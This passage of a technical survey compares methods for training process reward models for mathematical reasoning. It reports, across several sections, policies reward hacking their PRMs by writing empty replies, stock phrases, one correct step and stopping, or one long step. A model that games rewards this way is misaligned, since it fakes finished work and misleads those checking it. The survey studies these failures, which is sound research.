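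Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since the labels they used were noisy and a better training method might have made use of them. The reward models also became worse at solving problems, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solve rate falling from 45.2% to 25.8% after DPO training.

Scoring a solution requires running two models instead of one. This made the whole Best-of-N procedure about 40% slower than with an ordinary PRM when the generator was an 8B model, and about 10% slower when it was a 70B model. In these experiments, leaving out the reference model at test time reduced accuracy little or not at all.

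### PRIME: a reward model that follows the policy

Implicit rewards are easy to obtain, which matters most in reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. Making new rollout labels in every round would be very slow, but an implicit PRM needs only answer labels, which RLVR already produces for every solution. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used this to build a training method called PRIME.

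The policy, the reward model and the reference model start out identical, so every token's reward is initially zero. In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy. The reward model scores every token of the remaining solutions and then trains on whether their answers were correct. Each token's credit is the sum of the implicit rewards from that token to the end of the solution, plus the reward for the answer. Both parts are measured relative to the other solutions to the same problem. PPO then updates the policy using these credits.

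Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open Alibaba model, on 230,000 worked examples, then ran PRIME on 150,000 mathematics and coding problems. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 28.8% before reinforcement learning. After 240 training steps, it was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with answer rewards alone. PRIME reached 43.9% after 592 steps. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the final model averaged 48.9%, compared with 43.8% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the same model, which was fine-tuned on more than ten times as many examples.

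A PRIME training step took 28% longer than one with answer rewards alone (680 seconds against 531 on eight A800 GPUs). But PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, so it was about twice as fast overall. When used with three other reinforcement learning algorithms, PRIME beat answer rewards alone by 1.7 to 3.6 points after 240 steps. On a 1.1B model, PRIME finished 96 steps in 1.2 hours, compared with 13.9 hours for VinePPO, and was slightly more accurate (18.8% against 18.4%).

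The gains were less consistent when others ran the method. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, compared PRIME with answer rewards alone on four small models. PRIME scored 0.7 and 0.9 points higher on two Qwen models, and 0.3 and 0.6 points lower on two Llama models.

To test whether updating the reward model helps, Cui and colleagues trained another implicit PRM in advance on 500,000 extra solutions and kept it fixed. They measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. The fixed model started accurate but got steadily worse as the policy changed, while the updated ones improved. The best policy came from using the reward model with no advance training, perhaps because that model had learned only from the policy's own solutions.

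The PRIME paper concludes that updating the reward model mitigates reward hacking, and its reasoning is sound for one kind of hacking. *Stop Summation* (2025) objects to summing step rewards, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the errors accumulate and the policy can exploit steps whose scores are spuriously high. If the policy fills wrong solutions with such steps in PRIME, those solutions become new training examples of wrong answers with high totals, and the next update lowers the totals. But updating doesn't remove the reward for an invalid step that keeps leading to right answers. The accuracy test can't detect this problem either, because it compares whole solutions by their answers.

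Cui and colleagues also describe PRIME as a form of potential-based reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the added rewards have the same sum for every solution to a problem. PRIME's rewards sum to r(y), which differs between solutions, so errors in the reward model can still change which policy is best.

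When Gao and colleagues updated a variant of the implicit PRM on each new batch of solutions, its accuracy soon fell to about chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a fixed reward model. This happened because solutions to a given problem are mostly right or mostly wrong, depending on its difficulty. Giving more weight to the rarer outcome was enough to stabilise training.

### AutoPSV: watching for a drop in confidence

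An earlier method also gets step labels from a model trained on answers, but trains it on partial solutions directly. Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, train a verifier to predict the answer label after every step. Its output f_t approximates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. The method then computes the relative change in confidence,

$$
\Delta_t = \frac{f_{t+1} - f_t}{f_t}
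$$

and marks an error where this is −0.5 or lower, meaning that the confidence has at least halved. All later steps count as wrong too. If the verifier's confidence in the 16/65 solution is 0.8 after the first step and 0.2 after the cancelling, the change is −0.75 and the cancelling is the first error. These labels then train a second verifier. Once the first verifier exists, it can label solutions to problems that have no reference answer.

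Lu and colleagues tested the method on calculation errors, which they defined as equations whose two sides don't match. The −0.5 threshold gave a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.90. This is a good result, but a calculator could find these errors too. A correct equation such as 16/64 = 1/4 would not count as an error, even if the reasoning behind it were wrong. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) applies a similar test to ordinary outcome-trained reward models, judging each step by how much it changes the score.

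### How well implicit rewards locate errors

Yuan and Cui and their colleagues evaluated implicit rewards by final answers. Later studies used ProcessBench, and the results were weaker.

Gao and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which constrains only the total reward for a finished solution. For the 16/65 solution, rewards of −0.7, −0.7 and −0.6 would give the same total, and so the same loss, as the rewards in the earlier table. The rewards of all possible continuations would in principle determine how to divide the total among the steps, but the training data contain only a few solutions to each problem, and a model can fit them by rewarding formatting or other features that happen to correlate with right answers.

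Their remedy, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), keeps the log-ratio but, like AutoPSV, trains the score of every partial solution to predict the answer label. The Best-of-N figures are averages over two mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | ProcessBench F1, implicit PRM | ProcessBench F1, IPVRM | Best-of-N, implicit PRM | Best-of-N, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1% | 28.1% |
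| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3% | 20.7% |

On three of the four models, the two methods choose solutions about equally well, but IPVRM is clearly better at finding errors. Format may explain part of the gap, since the solutions in ProcessBench look different from those the reward models were trained on. Weighting early parts of a solution more heavily in IPVRM improved error-finding, while weighting late parts more heavily improved Best-of-N, so there is a partial tradeoff between the two abilities.

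Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, compared methods on the same set of solutions, the public Math-Shepherd data. Implicit PRMs located errors better than PRMs trained on rollout labels, which take far more compute to produce. On ProcessBench, the implicit PRMs scored 30.9 with a 3B model and 32.5 with a 7B one, while the PRMs trained on rollout labels scored 21.8 and 27.8. Both are far below the 56.5 that Zheng and colleagues got from the human labels in PRM800K. In Best-of-N the order was reversed. The PRM trained on rollout labels reached 53.8%, while the implicit PRM reached 49.6%, slightly below the 50.2% from a majority vote.

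### What the rewards still cost

These rewards require no extra labeling only if answer labels already exist. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which extends the idea to tasks such as online shopping, states that PRIME works only where outcomes are either right or wrong. That is slightly too strict, because Cui and colleagues rewarded programs by the fraction of tests they passed, but the method does need some outcome that can be checked.

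Answer labels also reward bad steps in solutions that reach the right answer, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 when computing 16/64 of 200. Cui and colleagues reply that the correctness of a step is an ambiguous target, since an incorrect step can help by ruling out an approach. That is a fair point about wrong steps that the solution later abandons, but it doesn't cover wrong steps that the answer depends on.

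Jia and colleagues tried to bring the rewards closer to correctness by changing how step scores combine. Their model estimates the probability p_t that the solution contains an error by step t. It then averages these probabilities instead of adding up scores, weighting each p_t in proportion to e^{p_t/α} so that the highest values count most. The constant α controls how strongly they dominate. Taking only the highest p_t failed because the model learned to score just the finished solution, not the steps before it. With the weighted average, ProcessBench scores rose to 37.6 for the 3B model and 40.2 for the 7B model.

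They then replaced the answer labels with a single label for each PRM800K solution, derived from its human step labels, without showing the model where any error was. A 4B model trained this way performed almost as well as one trained on every step label. This suggests that a model can learn to locate errors from one label per solution, if that label is based on the reasoning and not just the answer. In this experiment, though, people still had to read the solutions step by step to produce the labels.

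## Step scores from a model's own probabilities: the unsupervised process reward model

Rollouts and implicit rewards replace step labels with answer labels, so both need a reference answer for each training problem. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues at EPFL removed that requirement too in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. Their method, uPRM, trains a PRM on the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to the marks "correct" and "incorrect" after each step.

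### Scoring each possible first error

The scoring model is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model from Alibaba. It is prompted to judge a mathematical solution one step at a time and reply with only "+" or "−". The program inserts these marks itself, rather than letting the model generate them, and reads off the probability the model gave each one.

To score the possibility that the first error is at step j, the program marks every earlier step "+" and step j "−". The score is

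$$
S(j) = \log P(-\mid \text{step } j) + \sum_{t<j} \log P(+\mid \text{step } t)
$$

For "no error", every step gets a "+" and only the sum remains, now over all the steps. Suppose a solution to "What is 16/65 of 130?" has three steps, and the model's probabilities for "+" are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. Written as probabilities instead of logarithms, the scores are:

| First error | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
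| Write 16/65 × 130 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cancel the sixes to get 1/5 | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Take 1/5 of 130 to get 26 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.054 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.216 |

The scores add up to 1, and the cancelling step has the highest. The last step gets 0.8 because the cancelling step is already marked "+" in the model's input, and taking 1/5 of 130 is correct if 1/5 is right.

Multiplying probabilities penalises long solutions. If the model gives every step of a sound solution a 0.8 probability of being correct, an error at the first step scores 0.2 whatever the solution's length, while "no error" scores 0.21 for seven steps and 0.17 for eight. With eight steps, an error at step 1 therefore scores highest, even though the model rated each step as probably correct.

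### Judging several solutions together

The EPFL team's main addition is to score several solutions at once. The program puts them into one prompt, each with its marks, so that the model reads the later solutions after seeing how the earlier ones were marked. The joint score for N solutions is

$$
S(j_1,\dots,j_N) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S(j_n \mid \text{earlier solutions and their marks})
$$

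The earlier solutions work as examples. If steps that cancel digits are marked "−" in them, the model gives a higher probability to "−" after the next such step. A set of labels scores well when the model can predict each label from the ones before it. Labels based on whether each step is correct should be predictable, because the model has already learned a lot about correct mathematics.

Giving every solution the same label also makes the labels predictable. After a dozen identical labels, the model assigns a high probability to another one, whatever the next solution contains. The team found that the joint score could become spuriously high when every solution had its first step marked wrong, or when none had any error marked.

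Other label-free methods have the same problem. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, developed the joint inference that uPRM builds on. They found that it could settle on one answer to every question, so they added a reward for variety in the answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also look for labels that predict one another, and rule out the trivial solution with simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a question can't both be true. A policy trained on rewards from its own outputs can also end up giving one answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces this collapse to a part of the update that many problems share, and reports that removing that part prevented it.

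uPRM subtracts a penalty when too many solutions have one of the two extreme labels, "first step wrong" or "no error". Each solution n, with T_n steps, has a weight of

$$
W_n = 1 + \log\sqrt{T_n+1}
$$

and the penalty starts when solutions with extreme labels make up more than 75% of the total weight in the batch. For 13 solutions of five steps each, it starts with the tenth extreme label and takes 0.47 off the joint score if all 13 have one. Changing the threshold made no significant difference in the team's tests.

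The penalty assumes that a fair share of the solutions go wrong somewhere after the first step. This was a safe assumption for uPRM, which trained on the solutions in PRM800K without their labels, because most of these reach a wrong answer. OpenAI had selected the solutions with the help of a PRM trained on human labels, so human labels still influenced which solutions uPRM trained on.

Nobody would know in advance how many solutions to a new set of problems were sound. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested other label-free methods on training sets with very unequal shares of correct and incorrect examples, and none did reliably well.

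### Training the PRM

The PRM is a copy of the scoring model with a small set of trainable weights and an output layer that gives the probability that each step is correct. From these probabilities it computes a distribution p over the position of the first error, in the same way as in the table above. During training, it samples a position for each solution in a batch, and the unchanged scoring model computes the joint score. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring positions more likely. The full objective is

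$$
\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[S(j_1,\dots,j_N)\big] + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid \text{solution } n)\big)
$$

H is the entropy, which is high when the PRM spreads its probability over several positions. The constant γ sets the weight of the entropy term, which keeps the PRM from concentrating its probability on one position too early.

For a single solution, the optimal p(j) is proportional to e^{S(j)/γ}. With γ = 1, the PRM would match the scoring model's probabilities and assign the cancelling step a probability of 0.63. With γ = 3, it would be less confident, assigning 0.37 to that step and 0.26 to "no error". Most of the PRM's improvement over the scoring model should therefore come from joint scoring, where each label also affects the scores of the solutions after it.

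These effects on later solutions widen the gaps between good and bad labels, which is probably why γ = 1 was too weak in practice and the entropy fell almost to zero within 400 training steps. With γ = 9, the PRM stayed close to uniform. The team chose γ = 3 from the training curves, which doesn't require labels either.

Each batch held 80 steps, or about 13 solutions. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for an ordinary PRM trained on the human labels. The trained uPRM processes one solution at a time, so it takes no more compute to use than other PRMs.

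### Finding errors and choosing answers

The EPFL team used ProcessBench to compare uPRM with the scoring model used directly as a judge. The judge picks the position with the highest single-solution score. The table gives the F1 score and the two accuracies used to calculate it.

| Subset | Judge: errors located | Judge: sound solutions accepted | Judge: F1 | uPRM: errors located | uPRM: sound solutions accepted | uPRM: F1 |
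|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37% | 75% | 49.8 | 44% | 89% | 58.3 |
| MATH | 33% | 61% | 42.8 | 41% | 72% | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 22% | 46% | 29.4 | 35% | 55% | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19% | 44% | 26.6 | 34% | 48% | 39.8 |

uPRM is better on every subset, and by more on the harder ones. It still misplaces or misses the first error in more than half of the flawed solutions. Its average F1 of about 48 is well above the 37 of the judge, but below the 56.5 of Zheng and colleagues' PRM, which learned from human labels.

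The judge in this comparison is also weak, because it has to give its verdict in a single symbol without reasoning first. Both sides start from the same model and prompt, so the comparison is a clean test of the training method. But it doesn't show that uPRM beats the best use of that model, which could write an analysis of each step before judging it.

For Best-of-8, the team sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks. uPRM reached 60.1%, and a PRM trained on the human labels with the same model and data reached 60.0%. This is weak evidence of either PRM's quality, because all ten PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. One of them, the 7B PRM that Zhang and colleagues released, scores about 25 points higher than uPRM at finding errors on ProcessBench but only half a point higher here. Always choosing the best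 of the eight solutions would have given 69.1%.

uPRM was more useful with weaker policies and more samples. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 14.6% for one solution to 31.7% for 256. Searching step by step under uPRM's guidance beat a majority vote by 6.9 points. With larger policies, the majority vote was hard to beat and guided search made the results worse.

The team concludes that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly, which is true if the use is picking final answers.

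### Letting the worst step decide

For reinforcement learning, the EPFL team combined uPRM with PURE, a training method introduced by Cheng, Qiao and colleagues in *Stop Summation*. Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. Cheng and colleagues argue that this summation is the main reason policies learn to exploit PRMs. A policy can get a high total by taking many easy steps or by splitting its work into more steps, and one serious error barely reduces that total.

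PURE uses the lowest score instead. If r_1 to r_n are the step scores and w is the worst step, the credit for step t is

$$
G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}
$$

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, since these steps led to it. Later steps get nothing. Suppose a PRM gives these invented scores to a padded solution of the 16/65 problem:

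| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| Announce a plan to simplify the fraction | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Cancel the sixes to get 1/5 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Take 1/5 of 130 to get 26 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

A sound solution that rewrites the problem as 16 × 2 and gets 32 might score 0.3 on each of its two steps. Summing the step scores ranks the padded solution higher, 0.7 to 0.6, while taking the minimum ranks the sound one higher, 0.3 to −0.9.

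In practice, PURE uses a smooth version that fits into existing training code. It multiplies each score by a weight,

$$
r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{-r_k/T}}\; r_i
$$

and then adds up the results as usual. With T = 0.1, the value that Cheng and colleagues used, the cancelling step in the example gets more than 99.99% of the weight.

The minimum can favor unfinished solutions because adding a step can never raise it. A policy that has written one good step therefore cannot increase its score by writing another. If the policy stops after announcing its plan, the sum is 1.3 and the minimum is 0.6, so both methods score this unfinished solution higher than the sound one.

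Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the step scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy was worse than before training. It had learned to write out its thinking without solving the problem. When they used the minimum step score instead, the policy matched the MATH accuracy of one trained on answer rewards after about 30% as many training steps. But at step 270 it also began to exploit the PRM, with replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with empty replies. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for such a line can't account for the missing solution.

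To fix this, they added answer rewards on a random 10% of the problems (about 800). This kept training stable and gave the best average over five benchmarks. The last column leaves out AMC 2023, a high-school competition with 40 problems.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average, five benchmarks | Average without AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Answers only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
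| PRM only | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| PRM, with answers on 10% | 53.3% | 46.0% |

Nearly all of the gain from combining the rewards comes from nine extra problems on AMC 2023. On the other two models, the combination beat the better single reward by 2.0 and 2.7 points. The stronger argument for combining the rewards is that it prevented the collapse. The scores for the PRM alone come from the best saved version of the policy, and choosing that version requires answer labels.

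A policy can exploit answer rewards too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, training collapsed within five updates because the policy began producing long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers. The program that checked the answers gave these solutions full reward, and the PRM didn't penalize them because its training data contained nothing like them.

### Training policies with and without human labels

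The EPFL team repeated PURE's experiments with two PRMs, uPRM and the version trained on human labels, which differ only in how they were trained. They ran each combination of policy and reward three times. The table gives the average accuracy over MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. An asterisk means that the policy in at least one run learned to exploit the reward, so the score comes from the last version saved before that.

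| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 47.7% | 52.6% | 43.2% |
| Human-labelled PRM | too unstable to test | too unstable to test | 45.8%* |
| Human-labelled PRM, with answers on 10% | 47.2%* | too unstable to test | 46.5%* |
| uPRM | 48.6%* | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| uPRM, with answers on 10% | 48.2%* | 54.1% | 47.2% |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the human-labelled PRM collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, while training it with uPRM ran for all 532 iterations with no sign of collapse. Training the 1.5B model with the human-labelled PRM ran for several hundred iterations before collapsing, while training it with uPRM ran to completion.

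The gains in accuracy are weak evidence that uPRM's scores are right, because all of the policies in the uPRM experiments are Qwen2.5 models, and Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are wrong. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models did not. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues used a small Qwen3 model's own majority answers as labels and improved the model by training it on 32 problems where those labels were almost always wrong. The difference in stability is harder to attribute to the choice of policy, because it appears between two PRMs used with the same policies.

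Qwen2.5-7B learned to exploit both PRMs. With the human-labelled PRM, it began to write empty or nearly empty replies after about 30 iterations, and these received a reward of about 0.65. With uPRM, it began to write one correct step and stop after about 100 iterations. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that the absolute value leads to two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and ended there. uPRM gave this reply a reward of 0.99.

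These failures have different causes. The human-labelled PRM scored the empty line wrongly, because an empty line is not a correct step. uPRM's high score was accurate, because the opening step is valid, but the reward depends only on the validity of the worst step, not on whether the problem has been solved. Even a perfect judge of validity would have given the unfinished solution the maximum score.

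Adding answer rewards on 10% of the problems did not reliably delay the exploitation. In one run on the 1.5B model, the exploitation occurred earlier with answer rewards than without them. On the other 90% of the problems, a correct opening step still earns almost the maximum reward, which may be why answer rewards helped uPRM so little on Qwen2.5-7B.

To find out why uPRM was more robust, the EPFL team trained a third PRM with ordinary supervised training, like the human-labelled PRM, but on labels produced by uPRM. If uPRM's robustness came from reinforcement learning, this PRM should have been as fragile as the human-labelled one. But Qwen2.5-7B stopped giving empty replies and instead exploited the reward by writing its whole solution as a single long step. The PRM then gives only one score, which makes it an outcome reward model. The team concluded that the labels mattered more than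 the training procedure, but could not say why uPRM's labels had this effect.

Human labels do not necessarily make a PRM easy to exploit. Cheng and colleagues' PRM also learned from PRM800K, and the policy they trained on it alone did not exploit it until step 270. They used half the EPFL team's learning rate in those runs, which may account for some of the delay. But when they added answer rewards, they used the same learning rate as the EPFL team, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained stably, whereas training with the EPFL team's human-labelled PRM failed. Their PRM started from a smaller model specialised in mathematics, and such details seem to matter as much as who supplied the labels.

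### Errors a model shares with its judge

uPRM learns from the judgments of a Qwen2.5 model, starts from that same model and trains other Qwen2.5 models. If all of them make the same mistake, it is not obvious how training could remove it.

uPRM scores about 11 points higher than its own scoring model, so training clearly removed some mistakes. Joint scoring suggests that these were inconsistent labels. Suppose the scoring model marks cancelled digits as wrong in most solutions but misses them in one. The marks on the other solutions make a "−" more probable there too, which removes the inconsistency. But if the model marks the cancelling as correct everywhere, as it might with 16/64, where cancelling the 6s gives the right value, the most consistent labels are wrong. They would still get a high joint score, and nobody would notice the error without step labels.

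Results from similar methods fit this account. Wen and colleagues' method matched training on correct labels at judging solutions to GSM8K math problems, which the model knows well. It did no better than chance when the "better" of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, a preference the model couldn't guess. They also trained a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant with an unsupervised reward model. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with human labels, but it scored lower on mathematics and coding.

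Label-free training can also pick up a property that stands out more than correctness. Canavan and colleagues added irrelevant features to GSM8K solutions, such as a character in the prompt agreeing with one of them, and the methods' accuracy fell most for the most noticeable features. When the prompt asked for the factual accuracy of a set of political statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The study did not test uPRM. Its instructions and mathematical data probably make correctness the most noticeable feature, but a fluent or confident style could be just as noticeable.

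Rewards that come from the policy itself carry a greater risk, because they can strengthen an error in every round. He and colleagues worked this out for a policy that earns a reward for agreeing with its own majority answer. If that answer has probability p, the best policy under this reward gives it a probability of

$$
p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}
$$

where β controls how closely the policy must stay to its previous version. With β = 1, a wrong answer at 60% rises to 80% after one full round and 92% after two. He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence. Only three changed between right and wrong, two for the better and one for the worse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that training on majority answers became stable once the researchers masked the wrong ones, which supports the view that reinforced mistakes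 cause the collapse.

uPRM avoids this spiral because its scoring model stays fixed while the PRM trains, and the PRM stays fixed while the policy trains. Its mistakes therefore don't grow from round to round, but they don't go away either, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

A policy and its judge may also share fewer errors than their common origin suggests. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors in someone else's text. uPRM's prompt presents each step as text from the user, so the scoring model may catch errors it would have missed while solving the problem. Checking can also be easier than solving, though long proofs lack the easy check that arithmetic allows. He et al. had a model build arithmetic expressions that reach a target number and then grade its own attempts. Its grades became less accurate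 early in training but recovered, and its true success rate kept rising.

A judge from another model family is an obvious safeguard, and the EPFL team notes that the scoring model need not be the one that becomes the PRM. Lu, Teehan and colleagues compared 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). They measured how much more often a solution was correct if the checker had accepted it. Models gained least from checking their own solutions, slightly more from checkers in the same family, and most from checkers in other families. Strong solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family. Self-checking helped older models such as Qwen2.5 more than newer ones, so uPRM's results may overstate how well the method works if later models show the same pattern.

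A judge from another family will still share some errors with the policy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. As models improve, a judge from another developer may therefore catch fewer of the remaining errors.

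## Step verdicts by repeated checking, and how a policy exploited them: ScalePRM

uPRM's scoring model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, averages about 37 on ProcessBench when it judges each step with a single symbol. When prompted to write a critique instead, it averages 52.2, above uPRM's 48. A written check can also be repeated. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, used repeated checks to label steps without human step labels or reference answers. Their method is now called ScalePRM.

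### Sixteen checks of every solution

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B, acted as the verifier. It explained whether each step was correct, then answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct. It did this 16 times per solution, or about a million times in all. If v_i^(j) is the label that check j gives to step i, the voted label is

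$$
v_i^{*} = \arg\max_{v\,\in\,\{\text{correct},\,\text{incorrect}\}} \sum_{j=1}^{16} \mathbb{1}\big[v_i^{(j)} = v\big]
$$

The program then randomly picks one of the checks whose labels match the voted labels at every step, and that check becomes a training example for a 14B PRM.

Voting removes random mistakes but not systematic ones. If each check of a step is correct with probability 0.7, the majority of 16 is right about 95% of the time, counting ties as coin flips. At 0.4, the majority is right about 21% of the time. So if four in ten checks reject the invalid step of cancelling the sixes in 16/64, the vote will usually approve it.

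Rahman and colleagues compared this step vote with two alternatives. One takes a vote on the final yes-or-no verdict, then picks a random check that gave the winning verdict. Suppose 14 of 16 checks reject a solution to "What is 16/65 of 130?". Ten of them mark the cancelling step and everything after it as wrong, while four mark only the last step. The vote on the verdict rejects the solution, but there is a 4 in 14 chance that the chosen check places the error too late, whereas the step vote places it at the cancelling step.

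The other alternative is a meta-critique. The verifier checks the solution once, criticises its own check, and merges the two into a revised one. (DeepSeekMath-V2 also checks a critic's findings, and trains a model to do it.)

The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench. The plain PRM outputs only a label for each step and a final verdict, while PRM-CoT explains each label before giving it.

| Source of the training labels | PRM | PRM-CoT |
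|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, revised by meta-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the verdict, then meta-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Verifier shown the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Most of the gain comes from repeating the check, and voting on steps instead of verdicts adds less than a point. The best score is well above the 56.5 of the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels, but well below the 87.9 of o1-mini, which was only prompted.

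### What a reference answer adds, and what it hides

Showing the verifier the reference answer raised the score for a single check from 63.9 to 66.4, but step votes scored higher still without it. The reference answer helps when the solution's answer is different. For example, if the problem asks for 16/65 of 130 and the reference answer is 32, a solution ending in 26 must contain a mistake. But if the problem asks for 16/64 of 200 and both answers are 50, the match can make the verifier less likely to catch an error in the steps. The scores don't separate these two effects, and the comparison doesn't include step votes with the reference answer.

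A complete reference solution contains more information than a final answer. In *SPARE* (2026), Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych had a model compare each step of a solution with the steps of a reference. For each step, the model identifies the relevant parts of the question, the reference and the solution, explains its judgment, and assigns a label. Labeling the whole solution in one pass used 2.3 times fewer tokens than rollouts on MATH problems.

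On 56 MATH solutions that the team labelled by hand, SPARE got 76.2% of step labels right and rollouts got 76.4%. On 30 GSM8K solutions, SPARE got 87.5% right and rollouts got 87.3%. Despite their similar accuracy, the two methods made opposite mistakes. The table covers steps that could be judged against a single step of the reference or a single sentence of the question.

| | SPARE | Rollouts |
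|---|---|---|
| Correct steps labelled correct | 84% | 67% |
| Incorrect steps labelled incorrect | 70% | 85% |

Rollouts reject many correct steps, while SPARE is more lenient. SPARE instructs the model to count numerical similarity as a sign that two steps correspond, so a step that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes would match a reference step that divides the numerator and denominator by 16. The model would then have to detect that the method differs and is invalid.

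The PRMs trained on SPARE's labels are even more lenient. On the three harder ProcessBench subsets, a 3B model accepted 84% to 89% of sound solutions but located only 11% to 16% of errors, giving F1 scores between 19.6 and 27.1. ScalePRM scored 64.5 to 67.9 on these subsets, but it used a 14B PRM and a 32B verifier, so the gap is not a fair measure of the two labelling methods.

### Training a policy on the verdicts

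Rahman and colleagues used their PRMs to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first fine-tuned it on 113,000 worked solutions so that it would mark its own steps with tags. It then trained on 17,000 problems, with 16 solutions per problem and the group-relative advantage. The main reward was

$$
r = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid format}] \cdot y
$$

where y is 1 if the PRM's final verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, just as in RLVR. The PRM's step labels affect the reward only through the text it writes before its verdict. The verdict also concerns the answer, so a PRM could mark the cancelling in the 16/64 solution as incorrect and still give the solution full reward.

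The table shows averages across six mathematics benchmarks. The first column uses one answer per problem, chosen without random sampling, and the second averages over 16 sampled answers.

| Reward | One answer | 16 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| RLVR, with reference answers | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| PRM | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| PRM-CoT | 47.4% | 45.2% |

PRM-CoT beat RLVR on all six benchmarks by both measures, without using any reference answers. This is surprising, because RLVR's reward is a more accurate measure of whether an answer is right. Perhaps PRM-CoT withheld rewards from solutions that reached right answers by faulty steps, but the benchmarks score only final answers, so they can't test this. The plain PRM, which is better than PRM-CoT at finding errors on ProcessBench, produced a weaker policy, about level with RLVR's.

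For other comparisons, Rahman and colleagues averaged results from only MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. These averages come from separate measurements, so they are comparable only with one another. PRM-CoT reached 41.1%, RLVR 38%, the plain PRM 34.0%, and an ORM trained on the same votes 33.5%. A coin-flip reward left the policy at 29.7%, where it started. This control matters because Qwen2.5-Math models have sometimes improved with random rewards.

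The best result on these three benchmarks, 44.0%, came from a reward that does use the step labels. Selective advantage starts with the solution's advantage A and keeps it only for steps whose label agrees with its sign:

$$
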